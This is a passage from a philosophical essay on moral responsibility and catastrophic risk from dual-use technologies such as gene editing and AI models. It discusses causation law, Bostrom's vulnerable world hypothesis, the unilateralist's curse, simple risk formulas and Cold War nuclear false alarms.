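On this account a warhead is not neutral, but people can still disagree about which value it carries. If its function is to destroy cities, the value is a terrible one. A government that keeps warheads only to deter attack might compare them to a sea dike, which this literature often uses as an example of an artifact that embodies safety, but the comparison is weak because a dike protects people without threatening to kill anyone. Miller's test also gives different results for different devices. The explosive that India tested in 1974 could have been the same whether it was meant for mining or for war, whereas a warhead built to fit a long-range missile has features that only a weapon needs.

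The case for clearing the gene-editing kit is strong. Killing became part of dynamite's function, but one person's attack would not make it part of the kit's, because attacks would not explain why companies keep making the kits. If the kit carries any moral value, it is probably a good one.

A general AI model has so many intended uses that no single function stands out. People who call it neutral may mean only that its good and bad uses balance. Heyndels mentions a weaker version of the neutrality thesis, in which an artifact's conflicting values cancel out, but doubts that anyone could add those values up. An article on OEB Insights compares two still balls, one with nothing pushing it and the other with equal forces pushing it from opposite sides. The second ball will roll as soon as either force grows. An AI model could be neutral only in this second way, and new uses or users could upset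 the balance.

### How a tool changes what people choose

*When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things* (Morrow, 2013) argues against the neutrality of technology without asking where values are located. Morrow takes the neutrality thesis to mean that an invention can do more harm than good only if its users act out of ignorance or have vicious preferences, meaning preferences we could condemn them simply for having. Morrow rejects the thesis even under this definition, which counts a gas chamber as neutral because only vicious people would build or use one.

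The argument is that inventions make some goals easier to reach by reducing the time, effort, discomfort or money required. Morrow imagines Iris, who loves musicals and lives three hours from New York. Suppose (the figures are invented) that she values a Broadway show at 10 and a show at her local theatre at 6, and that each hour of travel lowers a show's value to her by 1. The six-hour round trip reduces Broadway's value to 4, so she goes to the local theatre. A fast train then cuts the round trip to two hours. Broadway is now worth 8 to her, so she goes to New York, even though her tastes haven't changed.

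The same process can do harm. Industrial fishing boats let each crew catch far more. If every crew catches that much, the fish run out, but a crew that holds back alone loses income without saving the fish. Nuclear weapons created a similar problem, according to Morrow. The great powers were in more danger if they all built arsenals, but any country could become a great power by building one while others had none.

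Someone might object that the crews are greedy, and that greed is a vice. Morrow answers that most people put their own livelihood first to some extent and that morality doesn't demand constant sacrifice, especially when one person's sacrifice would achieve almost nothing. The neutrality thesis is also of little use to anyone designing things for real people if it holds only in a world of saints. According to an essay on Morrow's argument published by IEET, a fisherman who understands the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some of the blame. That seems right to me, but it doesn't affect Morrow's claim about causes, because the fish would have lasted longer without the new boats. The essay also notes that technology can make good behaviour easier, as when better monitoring helps people enforce an agreement.

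Morrow suggests extending the model to people who are tempted to do wrong but have a conscience, which brings it closer to deliberate misuse. Let B be what such a person would gain from a wrongful act, K its practical cost, and M the weight of conscience. The person goes ahead when

B > K + M

If B is 10, K is 7 and M is 5, then K and M add up to 12, which is more than B, and the person holds back. If an invention lowers K to 4, the sum falls to 9 and the person acts, although M, the weight of conscience, is unchanged. The skill and knowledge needed for a biological attack are barriers of the kind that K measures. Someone with no wish to hurt anybody (B of zero or less) will not attack however low these barriers fall, so the effect depends on how many people are tempted. Still, people's choices depend partly on what the tool makes possible, so it is a mistake to treat them as separate from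 it.

### When does a later choice break the chain?

A person who gives in to temptation has still made a choice, and the law often treats such a choice as breaking the causal link between earlier actors and the harm. The best-known account is H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré's book *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains their account in three steps. The first step is to identify all the conditions without which the harm would not have happened. The second is to pick out the free and informed human actions and the freak coincidences from these, and treat the rest as background. Under the third, an action or coincidence counts as a cause only if no other free action or coincidence comes between it and the harm.

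The entry illustrates the rule with a man who sets a bomb against a prison wall to free inmates, knowing that the blast will almost certainly kill a guard. He lights the fuse and leaves, but it goes out. A stranger then relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion. Under the usual doctrine, the man who planted the bomb did not legally cause the guard's death.

For the stranger's act to have this effect, he must be a responsible adult, or close to one, who acts voluntarily, not under threat, and for reasons that the first man did not give him. He must also be seriously at fault, usually because he intends the harm. Carelessness is not enough. If courts applied this rule to the makers of a dual-use technology, the makers would be better protected when a user committed murder than when a user caused harm carelessly.

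English courts have applied the rule broadly. In 2007 the House of Lords held that someone who supplies an illegal drug is "never" guilty of manslaughter if the buyer freely takes it and dies, provided that the buyer was a fully informed and responsible adult (WLR Daily, *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, 2007). In April 2026 the Court of Appeal (2026) relied on that decision when it quashed Benjamin Field's conviction for murdering Peter Farquhar, who had died after taking a sedative and drinking whisky. The trial judge had effectively told the jury that Farquhar's decision to drink could not count as voluntary if Field had given him the whisky while secretly intending him to die. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because Field's hidden intention did not change what Farquhar knew he was drinking. It also found other faults in the judge's directions. It ordered a retrial and let the prosecution appeal to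 the Supreme Court, so the law may change.

These cases concern people who took something themselves, whereas the victims of an engineered disease would not have chosen to be exposed. So although respect for the victim's decisions makes the drug ruling attractive, it gives no reason to excuse a supplier whose customer kills other people. Hart and Honoré's rule can still excuse that supplier, as it excuses the man who planted the bomb, but the rule needs a different justification.

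Courts do not follow the rule consistently either. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the Cambridge Law Journal, gives the example of a gunman who uses a hostage as a shield. If a police officer shoots and kills the hostage, the gunman can still be responsible for the death, although the officer fired freely and deliberately. The article favours the philosopher Joel Feinberg's principle that the more a person's behaviour is to be expected, the less likely it is to break the connection with whoever set it off. Under this principle, a toolmaker's responsibility would depend heavily on how predictable the misuse was.

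Foreseeability matters because people have no reason to guard against a danger that nobody could have anticipated, so punishing them for it would be unfair and would not make anyone more careful. Some courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen what another person later did. An AI company that has judged its own model able to help people make known weapons could hardly claim to be surprised by such misuse. But foreseeability alone can't justify blame, or we would blame carmakers for every drunk-driving death.

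A related test is whether the harm that occurred is the kind that made the earlier conduct risky. If a laboratory leaves anthrax in an unlocked refrigerator and a thief steals and uses it, the thief's free choice is a poor excuse for the laboratory, because locking the refrigerator is meant to prevent theft. Laboratories that ship ordinary plasmids to other researchers haven't neglected any such precaution.

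Someone may be responsible for a harm without having caused it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* notes that the law often holds people liable for helping others to do harm, or for giving them the opportunity. The law also makes employers answer for wrongs their employees commit at work, and it punishes some conduct that hurts nobody, such as possessing a firearm illegally. So a maker who isn't a cause under Hart and Honoré's rule for earlier actors could still be at fault for supplying the means.

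### Supplying the means

Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 rifle, told *The Times* in 2006 that he did not worry when people used his guns for defence or national liberation. When he saw peaceful people killed with them, he said, "I get very distressed and upset". He calmed himself by remembering that he had invented the rifle to protect his country. Forge, in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, doubts that this should calm him. A weapons researcher never shoots anybody, so the rule against unjustified harm doesn't apply directly to the research. Forge therefore adds the means principle, under which people who knowingly supply others with a way of doing harm act wrongly, except where that harm can be justified. Weapons designers can't claim they didn't know they were providing such means, because weapons exist to kill people and destroy things.

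Weapons makers can argue that some harm is justified, as when a country is fighting off an invader. Forge accepts this but points out that researchers produce designs as well as weapons. A design can last for centuries, long after the weapons built from it have rusted, and enthusiasts still build the one-armed catapults of the ancient world. Leo Szilard pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. By the time the bombs were ready, Germany was no longer a threat. Szilard and other scientists argued for a demonstration on an uninhabited island, but the US government dropped two bombs on Japanese cities.

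Forge (2014), in *The Case Against Weapons Research*, concludes that appeals to defence and deterrence cannot justify weapons research at all, because researchers cannot know how others will use their designs. A designer may intend a weapon only to deter and so prevent harm, but Forge argues that deterrence is a relationship between particular states at a particular time, and the design outlasts it. NATO kept nuclear-armed cruise missiles to deter the Warsaw Pact armies in Eastern Europe. When the Cold War ended, there were no hostile armies left to deter, and the United States rearmed cruise missiles from its stockpile and fired them in the Gulf Wars. Defensive weapons have the same problem, since an aggressor can use a missile shield to block its victim's retaliation.

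This conclusion seems too strong. The future benefits of a design are as hard to know as its harms, and a country that gives up weapons research may face a neighbour that hasn't. Forge himself imagines a scientist in a small state threatened by a nuclear power, and admits that she faces a real dilemma. He earlier advised scientists to work on weapons only under an immediate threat, keep the patents, and license the designs until the danger has passed. He concedes that this may sound utopian. It would also do little about what other people had learned in the meantime.

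### Does the principle reach makers of general capabilities?

Forge's argument about time also applies to general capabilities. A published method for altering a virus lasts at least as long as a rifle design, and copies of an AI model could outlast the company that trained it. But if an unknowable future were reason enough to condemn research, we would have to condemn most of biology and computer science.

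The rest of the principle fits these makers less well. A company that sells gene-editing kits may know that somebody could misuse one but have no reason to suspect the customer who placed a particular order. The exception for justified harm is a bigger problem. Releasing a plague is never justified, so on a strict reading nobody may knowingly supply anything that might contribute to one, including textbooks and laboratory glassware. To apply the principle sensibly to a general capability, we have to weigh its benefits against the likely harm and consider whether the maker took reasonable precautions. In Forge's original version, the only test is whether the harm is justified.

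The revised principle can still be demanding. A supplier who learns that a customer wants to hurt people has no excuse for filling the order. A developer who can block help with dangerous viruses while leaving the rest of a model available has less excuse than Kalashnikov, who could not design a rifle that was unusable against civilians. The case for blame is weakest when a maker supplies something widely useful, has no particular reason to suspect the buyer, and could not have made misuse harder without losing much of the benefit.

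Each side accuses the other of making excuses for people. Pitt says that blaming technology lets its users off. Miller replies that arms dealers excuse themselves by claiming that technology is neutral, and that Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, admitted exploiting technicians who thought their work had nothing to do with morality. There is no reason to assume, as both worries do, that more blame for the maker means less for the user. A murderer is no less guilty because the gun dealer knew of the plan. Heyndels, who thinks artifacts carry values, still holds that only people are responsible for them.

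### Blame and likelihood

People can separate nuclear weapons from general capabilities without the value-neutrality thesis, and their case is probably stronger without it. If no artifact carries values, a warhead is as neutral as a gene-editing kit. Heyndels's account supports the contrast much better, because a warhead and a gene-editing kit have different functions. The claim that a general capability causes catastrophe only through deliberate misuse doesn't depend on neutrality either, since it is about what has to happen before people die.

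Who is to blame for a catastrophe is also a separate question from how likely it is. Suppose two technologies can each cause a catastrophe only if someone freely decides to misuse them. The chance that someone will do so over the next century is one in a thousand for the first and one in two for the second. Hart and Honoré's rule would treat the user as the cause and clear the makers in both cases. But a government deciding which technology to restrict would need to know how much the risks differ, and it could not learn that from a court's judgment about who was at fault.

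Rules about blame can still make misuse less likely, because makers who expect to be held responsible for it have a reason to add safeguards and turn away suspicious customers. Morrow warns that such rules could also discourage useful inventions, because few engineers would develop something new if society might punish them for abuses they could not have imagined.

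## How likely is catastrophe when many people could choose it?

Suppose one person in a million would use a certain capability to cause a catastrophe in any given year. If nine people have the capability, a catastrophe is unlikely, but if a million people have it, someone will probably cause one within a year.

To put this more generally, let N be the number of people, groups or governments that hold the capability, q the chance that any one of them tries to cause a catastrophe in a given year, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. Each holder then has a chance of qs of causing a catastrophe that year, and a chance of 1 − qs of not causing one. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them causes one is 1 − qs multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one does is therefore

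1 − (1 − qs)^N

The inputs in these three cases are invented, and only illustrate how the formula behaves.

| Case | Holders (N) | Yearly chance of trying (q) | Chance of success (s) | Yearly chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few governments | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | About 0.9% |
| Many people, easy method | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | About 63% |
| Many people, hard method | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1% |

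Each person with the easy method is a thousand times less likely to try than one of the nine governments, but together these people create a yearly risk about 70 times as high as the governments do. People with the hard method have the same motives, and the risk from them is roughly equal to that from the governments only because the task is difficult.

The average number of catastrophes per year is the number of people who hold the means (N), times the chance that each tries in a given year (q), times the chance that an attempt succeeds (s). When this average is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one catastrophe that year. If a million people hold an easy method that nearly always works, keeping the yearly risk near 1 per cent requires each holder's chance of trying it that year to be no more than about one in a hundred million.

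*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses nearly the same formula to estimate how long civilizations last once many of their members can engineer living things. If E people could each end a civilization, and each has a chance P of doing so in any year, the chance that it survives y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). Adding people therefore has the same effect as adding years, so a million people create about as much risk in one year as nine equally dangerous people would in 111,000 years. The paper roughly estimates how many people have the skill from the number of scientific authors, and arrives at a median survival time for our own civilization of decades to centuries. That estimate deserves little weight, because many people who can publish a biology paper could not start a pandemic, and nobody has measured how many of them would want to.

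### What the formula leaves out

Using the holders' average chance gives almost the same answer even if their chances differ, as long as each one is small. Independence is a much stronger assumption, because it means one person's attempt has no effect on anyone else's. But a successful attack could inspire imitators, which would raise q, or frighten governments into restricting access, which would lower N.

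The reason s is low also matters. With the hard method, every attempt has its own 1 per cent chance of success, so if people keep trying at the same rate, the chance of a catastrophe over a century is about 63 per cent. But if the uncertainty is about whether the method works at all, with a 1 per cent chance that it always works and a 99 per cent chance that it never does, the chance of a catastrophe over a century is only about 1 per cent. The first attempt is just as likely to succeed as before, but repeating a method that never works adds no risk.

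Protective measures affect different parts of the formula. Limits on access reduce N, vetting reduces q among those who still have access, and vaccines or detectors reduce s. A defence that stops the simplest attacks can also reduce the number of capable attackers, if only highly skilled people can still succeed. Reducing any of the three tenfold cuts the average number of catastrophes tenfold. If the average was 0.1 a year, the yearly risk falls from about 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If it was ten a year, the risk only falls from near certainty to 63 per cent, so even a good measure achieves little by itself against a method that is both easy and widespread.

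### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, makes a similar argument about technology as a whole. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mildly harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since humanity has not been especially careful and cannot uninvent a technology.

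Bostrom's main example is a version of history with "easy nukes". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, instead of scarce plutonium or enriched uranium. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed students would have speculated about the reason, and sooner or later one of them would have published it. Confiscating the world's glass would have taken far too long. Meanwhile, some people would have blown up cities out of hatred or delusion, to extort money, or to see what would happen.

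Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. That would be more than 8,000 of the world's eight billion people, and they would not need to cooperate, or even know of each other, to destroy hundreds of cities.

The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

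- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems when states' vital interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He describes four ways a world could be vulnerable.

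| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it | Easy nukes |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain strong reasons to use a devastating capability | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first is safe |
| 2b | Very many people gain from acts that each do slight damage | Much worse global warming |
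| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and careful people set it off by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small, bulky nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive that. But if five such people could make a disease that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

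Bostrom accepts that in a Type 1 world the capability does harm only if someone deliberately misuses it, but he still concludes that devastation could be the default outcome. Both can be true because only one or a few of the people with the capability need to choose misuse. In a large enough population, the people most inclined to do so will have very unusual motives, whatever everyone else wants.

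Bostrom thinks people could change the conditions that make civilization vulnerable, so he does not conclude that it is doomed. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. This seems fair, because the thought experiment makes it very plausible that an easy way to kill millions would be disastrous but gives no evidence that such a method exists. In *The Ethics and Security Challenge of Gene Editing*, published in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, the political scientist Yelena Biberman suggests that CRISPR may be a black ball. So far it looks more like a grey one, because editing a gene is only a small part of what an attacker would have to do.

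### When well-meaning people act alone

Much the same arithmetic applies to people who mean no harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and each of whom can take some action without the others' consent. Each member judges the action separately, with some error. A harmful action goes ahead if even one member overestimates it enough to think it worthwhile. In effect, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

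If each of N people independently has a chance p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In the main example in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity", the action's true value is −1 and people's errors in judging it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which makes p about 16 per cent. The chance that someone goes ahead is then about 50 per cent with four people and 97 per cent with twenty. The paper also describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries could each cool the Earth by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead.

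In 1859, for example, a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia to hunt and to remind him of home. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but only one person had to do it to start a plague that destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse matters for deliberate misuse mainly because it can increase the number of people who hold a capability. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. They did not want to help anyone attack a city. Governments still needed materials and factories to build a hydrogen bomb, but where knowledge is the main barrier, one such publication could greatly increase N.

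To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could pool their information, vote, or defer to an existing institution. If they can't communicate, each could require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, if only one person is able to act, that person should go ahead when the estimated value is above zero, but if four people are able to, each should wait for an estimate above 1.

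*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who take their own fallibility into account largely escape the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues agree that ideally rational people could do this, but doubt that real people can manage the calculation. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly, defending people who act without society's consent. One example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers and revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues accept that mavericks may have done more good than harm overall, but suggest that we may remember their successes better than their failures. Their case for caution is strongest where a mistake is irreversible, as when someone publishes a dangerous method.

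### Why deterrence works less well on individuals

In the earlier model of deterrence, an attacker with 10 to gain and 990 to lose should hold back if the chance of retaliation is above 1 per cent. If investigators would identify only one anonymous attacker in 200, the chance of punishment is 0.5 per cent, so the attack looks worthwhile.

The model also assumes that retaliation cancels the attacker's gain, which is reasonable for a government whose invasion fails. It is a poor assumption for someone who wants people to die, because a later arrest doesn't bring the victims back. If the gain is G, the punishment costs the attacker C, and the chance of punishment is p, the attack is worth

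G − pC

When C is smaller than G, this stays above zero even if punishment is certain. C is very small for people who don't mind dying, and it may be negative for those who welcome death. Bostrom concludes that deterrence is inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology, even if the police catch every attacker.

Deterrence still works on most people. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) points out that states and political terrorists usually want themselves, or at least their own group, to survive. North Korea and al-Qaeda have tried to change the world, which they could not do if everyone were dead. Deterrence therefore greatly reduces q but cannot bring it to zero, and with a million holders even a tiny q could matter. Good defences might reduce q further, because someone willing to die may still be deterred by the prospect of failure.

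### How many people have wanted mass killing?

Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of q. Torres complains that writers on these risks have studied dangerous tools in great detail but have hardly looked at the people who might use them. To show why both matter, Torres imagines a peaceful species with many technologies that could wipe it out and a warlike species with only one. The first species' world is more dangerous if we consider only the tools, but the second species is more likely to destroy itself.

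Torres then asks who would press a doomsday button if everyone had one. To want human extinction, a person would have to accept their own death and want everyone else to die, which rules out most violent people. Torres thinks the two students who attacked Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 would have pressed it. They killed 13 people, and might have killed hundreds more in the cafeteria if their propane bombs had exploded. Torres is guessing about the button, though, because someone who hates a school may not want everyone dead.

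Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, describe several groups and individuals who have wanted, or claimed to want, to destroy humanity or civilization. Aum Shinrikyo and other apocalyptic movements believed that the present world had to end before a better one could begin. Some radical environmentalists have regarded people as a disease of the planet. A 1989 article in *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would kill only humans, and a group called RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. A third possible motive is a version of utilitarianism in which the only goal is to minimize suffering, which could seem to justify ending all life. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has openly adopted it.

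Kallenborn and Ackerman think that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people almost certainly want to exterminate humanity, but that such people's ambitions have always far exceeded their abilities. A plot that takes several people faces an important obstacle, because they must all share the aim, or at least go along with it, and few ideologies could unite a group around killing everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the likelihood of terrorists causing human extinction or a global collapse to be extremely low in the near to medium term. Killing millions would be much easier, so the risk of a smaller catastrophe could be considerably greater.

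Evidence from laboratories is also fairly reassuring. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes discussions with Swiss life scientists from more than 30 academic institutes. Only one participant had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse of biological material. Most thought the risk was very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. Some pointed out that the tools had been available for years, yet the 2001 anthrax letters were the only large-scale misuse of research. But scientists may not notice a careful attacker among their colleagues, and they have an interest in avoiding new rules.

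No deliberate biological attack has caused a catastrophe in the 25 years since the anthrax letters. Like the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945, this is evidence only against high estimates of the yearly risk. If the risk were 63 per cent a year, as with the invented easy method, the chance of 25 years without a catastrophe would be about 1 in 70 billion, but at 1 per cent a year it would be about 78 per cent. The record is also a poor guide to a future in which many more people have the skill to carry out such an attack.

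Reducing the number of people with such motives might help less than expected. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type 1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. Halving it makes a decisive difference only if the number of attackers needed for devastation falls between the old size of the residual and the new one. We don't know whether a future technology would require one attacker or a million. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten in that range, the chance that it falls between the two sizes is about 5 per cent. For a range from one to a thousand, the chance is about 10 per cent.

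### Is the danger exaggerated?

The history of biological attacks suggests that few people have both the skill and the motive to carry one out, which is one reason to doubt these calculations. Even if one in a million people in general would attempt mass murder in a given year, the figure among trained virologists might be one in a hundred million. If a million virologists had an easy method, the yearly risk would then be about 1 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

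This protection depends on skill remaining hard to acquire. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats it as a myth that do-it-yourself biology could supply bioterrorists with the knowledge, tools and equipment they need. *The Bioethicist Who Cried "Synthetic Biology"* (2017) similarly calls it partly a myth that a malicious "biohacker" could design, grow, prepare and spread a pathogen from a suburban garage without falling ill or making anyone suspicious. But Kallenborn and Ackerman mention iGEM, an annual competition in which school and university students engineer organisms. Some of the winning projects would have required experienced staff in advanced laboratories only several years earlier. As less training is needed, the people who hold a capability become more like the general population, and q among them should rise towards the general rate.

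New technology also helps defenders. If the number of capable people grows tenfold while better vaccines and detectors make each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, the risk stays the same. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to scenarios like easy nukes. Bostrom accepts that protective technologies can end a vulnerability, and recommends developing them before the dangerous ones. He worries that the defence may come too late, or that attackers may keep the advantage however far technology advances. There is no general reason to expect either side to win, so each technology has to be judged separately.

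*The Bioethicist Who Cried “Synthetic Biology”* is more critical of how people argue about the subject. In the standard argument it describes, some people want mass destruction, disease is one way to achieve it, and a new technology will make attacks easier, cheaper and simpler to hide, so bioterrorists will probably use it. The paper rightly objects that this conclusion doesn't follow. A technology that makes an attack a hundred times easier raises a one-in-a-billion chance only to one in ten million. Writers made much the same prediction about recombinant DNA in the 1970s and later about synthetic biology and gene editing, often with the same few examples.

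The paper also argues that the world would probably have a warning before a catastrophe, which it defines as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. An attack that killed a million people would fall far short of that, but governments would respond with such strict controls that another attack would become much less likely. A catastrophe would therefore have to happen before a smaller attack had prompted those controls, which the paper considers possible but not very likely.

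This is a good point against assuming that q, s and N stay constant. It is less reassuring if the first successful attack uses a highly contagious disease, because the attacker might not be able to limit the deaths to a million. New controls also take time, and there could be only hours or days to respond if, as Bostrom imagines, a blogger explained how to turn a newly published result into a weapon. And many people would consider a million deaths a catastrophe. But the paper is right to compare risks. It notes that even if bioterrorism killed 100,000 people a year, that would be far fewer than the 842,000 deaths a year it attributes to unsafe drinking water.

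### The dangers of watching everyone

Bostrom argues that a general solution to Type 1 vulnerabilities would require policing so effective that states could stop attackers before they act. He illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear. Software would analyse the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

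Even highly accurate software would flag many innocent people. Imagine that one person in a million is planning an attack, and that the software flags every plotter but also one innocent person in a thousand. Among eight billion people, it would flag 8,000 plotters and about eight million innocent people. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With these invented figures, the ratio would be a thousand to one.

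Biberman objects that Bostrom's remedy would destroy privacy and civil liberty, which are among the most valuable parts of the civilization it is supposed to save. Hanson also warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government could fall permanently into the wrong hands. He says he has not weighed all the arguments for and against these measures. These objections are strong reasons to look for less drastic remedies, but they don't reduce the original danger.

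Total surveillance could also create a new risk of catastrophe, because it replaces many people who might each do great harm with a few rulers who control everybody. If a government with that much power had a 1 per cent chance each year of turning to mass murder, the risk would be about the same as from a million people with the hard method. The power to cause a catastrophe already tends to be concentrated. *Who shapes global risk* observes that ordinary people have no influence over whether India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war. The people most responsible for a global catastrophe might not have wanted to destroy anything. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, proposes combining the study of people who want to destroy the world with Luke Kemp's work on "Agents of Doom", which is about who would bear the most responsibility for such a catastrophe.

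## Can catastrophe come without anyone choosing it?

A catastrophe could happen without anyone wanting it, so counting the people who might choose to cause one leaves out part of the risk. A government could launch missiles after a false alarm, or a microbe could escape from a laboratory working to prevent disease. Millions of individually harmless purchases could add up to serious damage, and rival governments could push each other into a war that both would rather avoid. If a general capability could kill millions in any of these ways, then such capabilities can cause catastrophe without being misused.

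### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a screen at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. Software that simulated a Soviet attack for a computer test had somehow reached the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

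The same picture appeared at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's command centre. An officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that brings in the president. Within about a minute, officers noticed that the warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. They declared the alarm false in less than six minutes. These details come from Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memorandum to President Carter, which Odom (1979), a White House military aide, forwarded to his superiors in *NORAD False Alarm*. Ten fighters took off during the alarm, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board.

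Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of any American nuclear force. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had the best information, but also a strong reason to reassure people. Sources also disagree about the date of the best-known story from these years. In it, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call at three in the morning about 2,200 Soviet missiles and was a minute from waking the president when another call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this to 9 November 1979, and Kimball to 3 June 1980. On that June night, a faulty 46-cent computer chip changed some of the zeros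 to 2s in routine messages about the number of missiles launched, and American bomber crews started their engines.

The Soviet Union's most famous false alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, at a command centre south of Moscow. Chatham House, a British research institute, has reconstructed it mainly from interviews with the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov. A new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more, and gave its warning the highest reliability rating. Petrov checked the readings from other satellites, which matched. Poor weather prevented any visual check, and no radar had confirmed the launches. He thought an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles and come from more than one base. He told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he later estimated that the odds of a real attack had been 50/50.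 Sunlight reflecting onto the satellites' infrared sensors had caused the alarm.

Petrov's reputation as the man who saved the world probably overstates what he did. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that "nobody would've pressed the button" on that information. He said the alert went up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov could neither order a launch nor stop one. Soviet leaders would first have issued a preliminary command, and decided to fire only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003) likewise argues that launching on warning was never the main Soviet plan. Chatham House is unsure whether the warning bypassed Petrov, and gives his judgement much more weight. It notes that he had a scientific background and was covering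 for a sick colleague, so someone less sceptical could easily have been on duty.

### How likely is a war by mistake?

According to RAND, an American research organisation, the United States does not appear to use any method consistently to assess the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), the most detailed public attempt, uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure. In the simplest branch, a false alarm has to be serious enough to prompt a threat assessment conference, officers have to pass it on to the president, and the president has to launch before anyone discovers the mistake.

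American records show an average of 0.86 threat assessment conferences a year from 1977 to 1983. If one in ten of these reached the president, and a president launched in one in ten of those cases (both fractions are invented), the yearly chance of a mistaken American launch would be about 0.86 × 0.1 × 0.1, or a little under 1 per cent.

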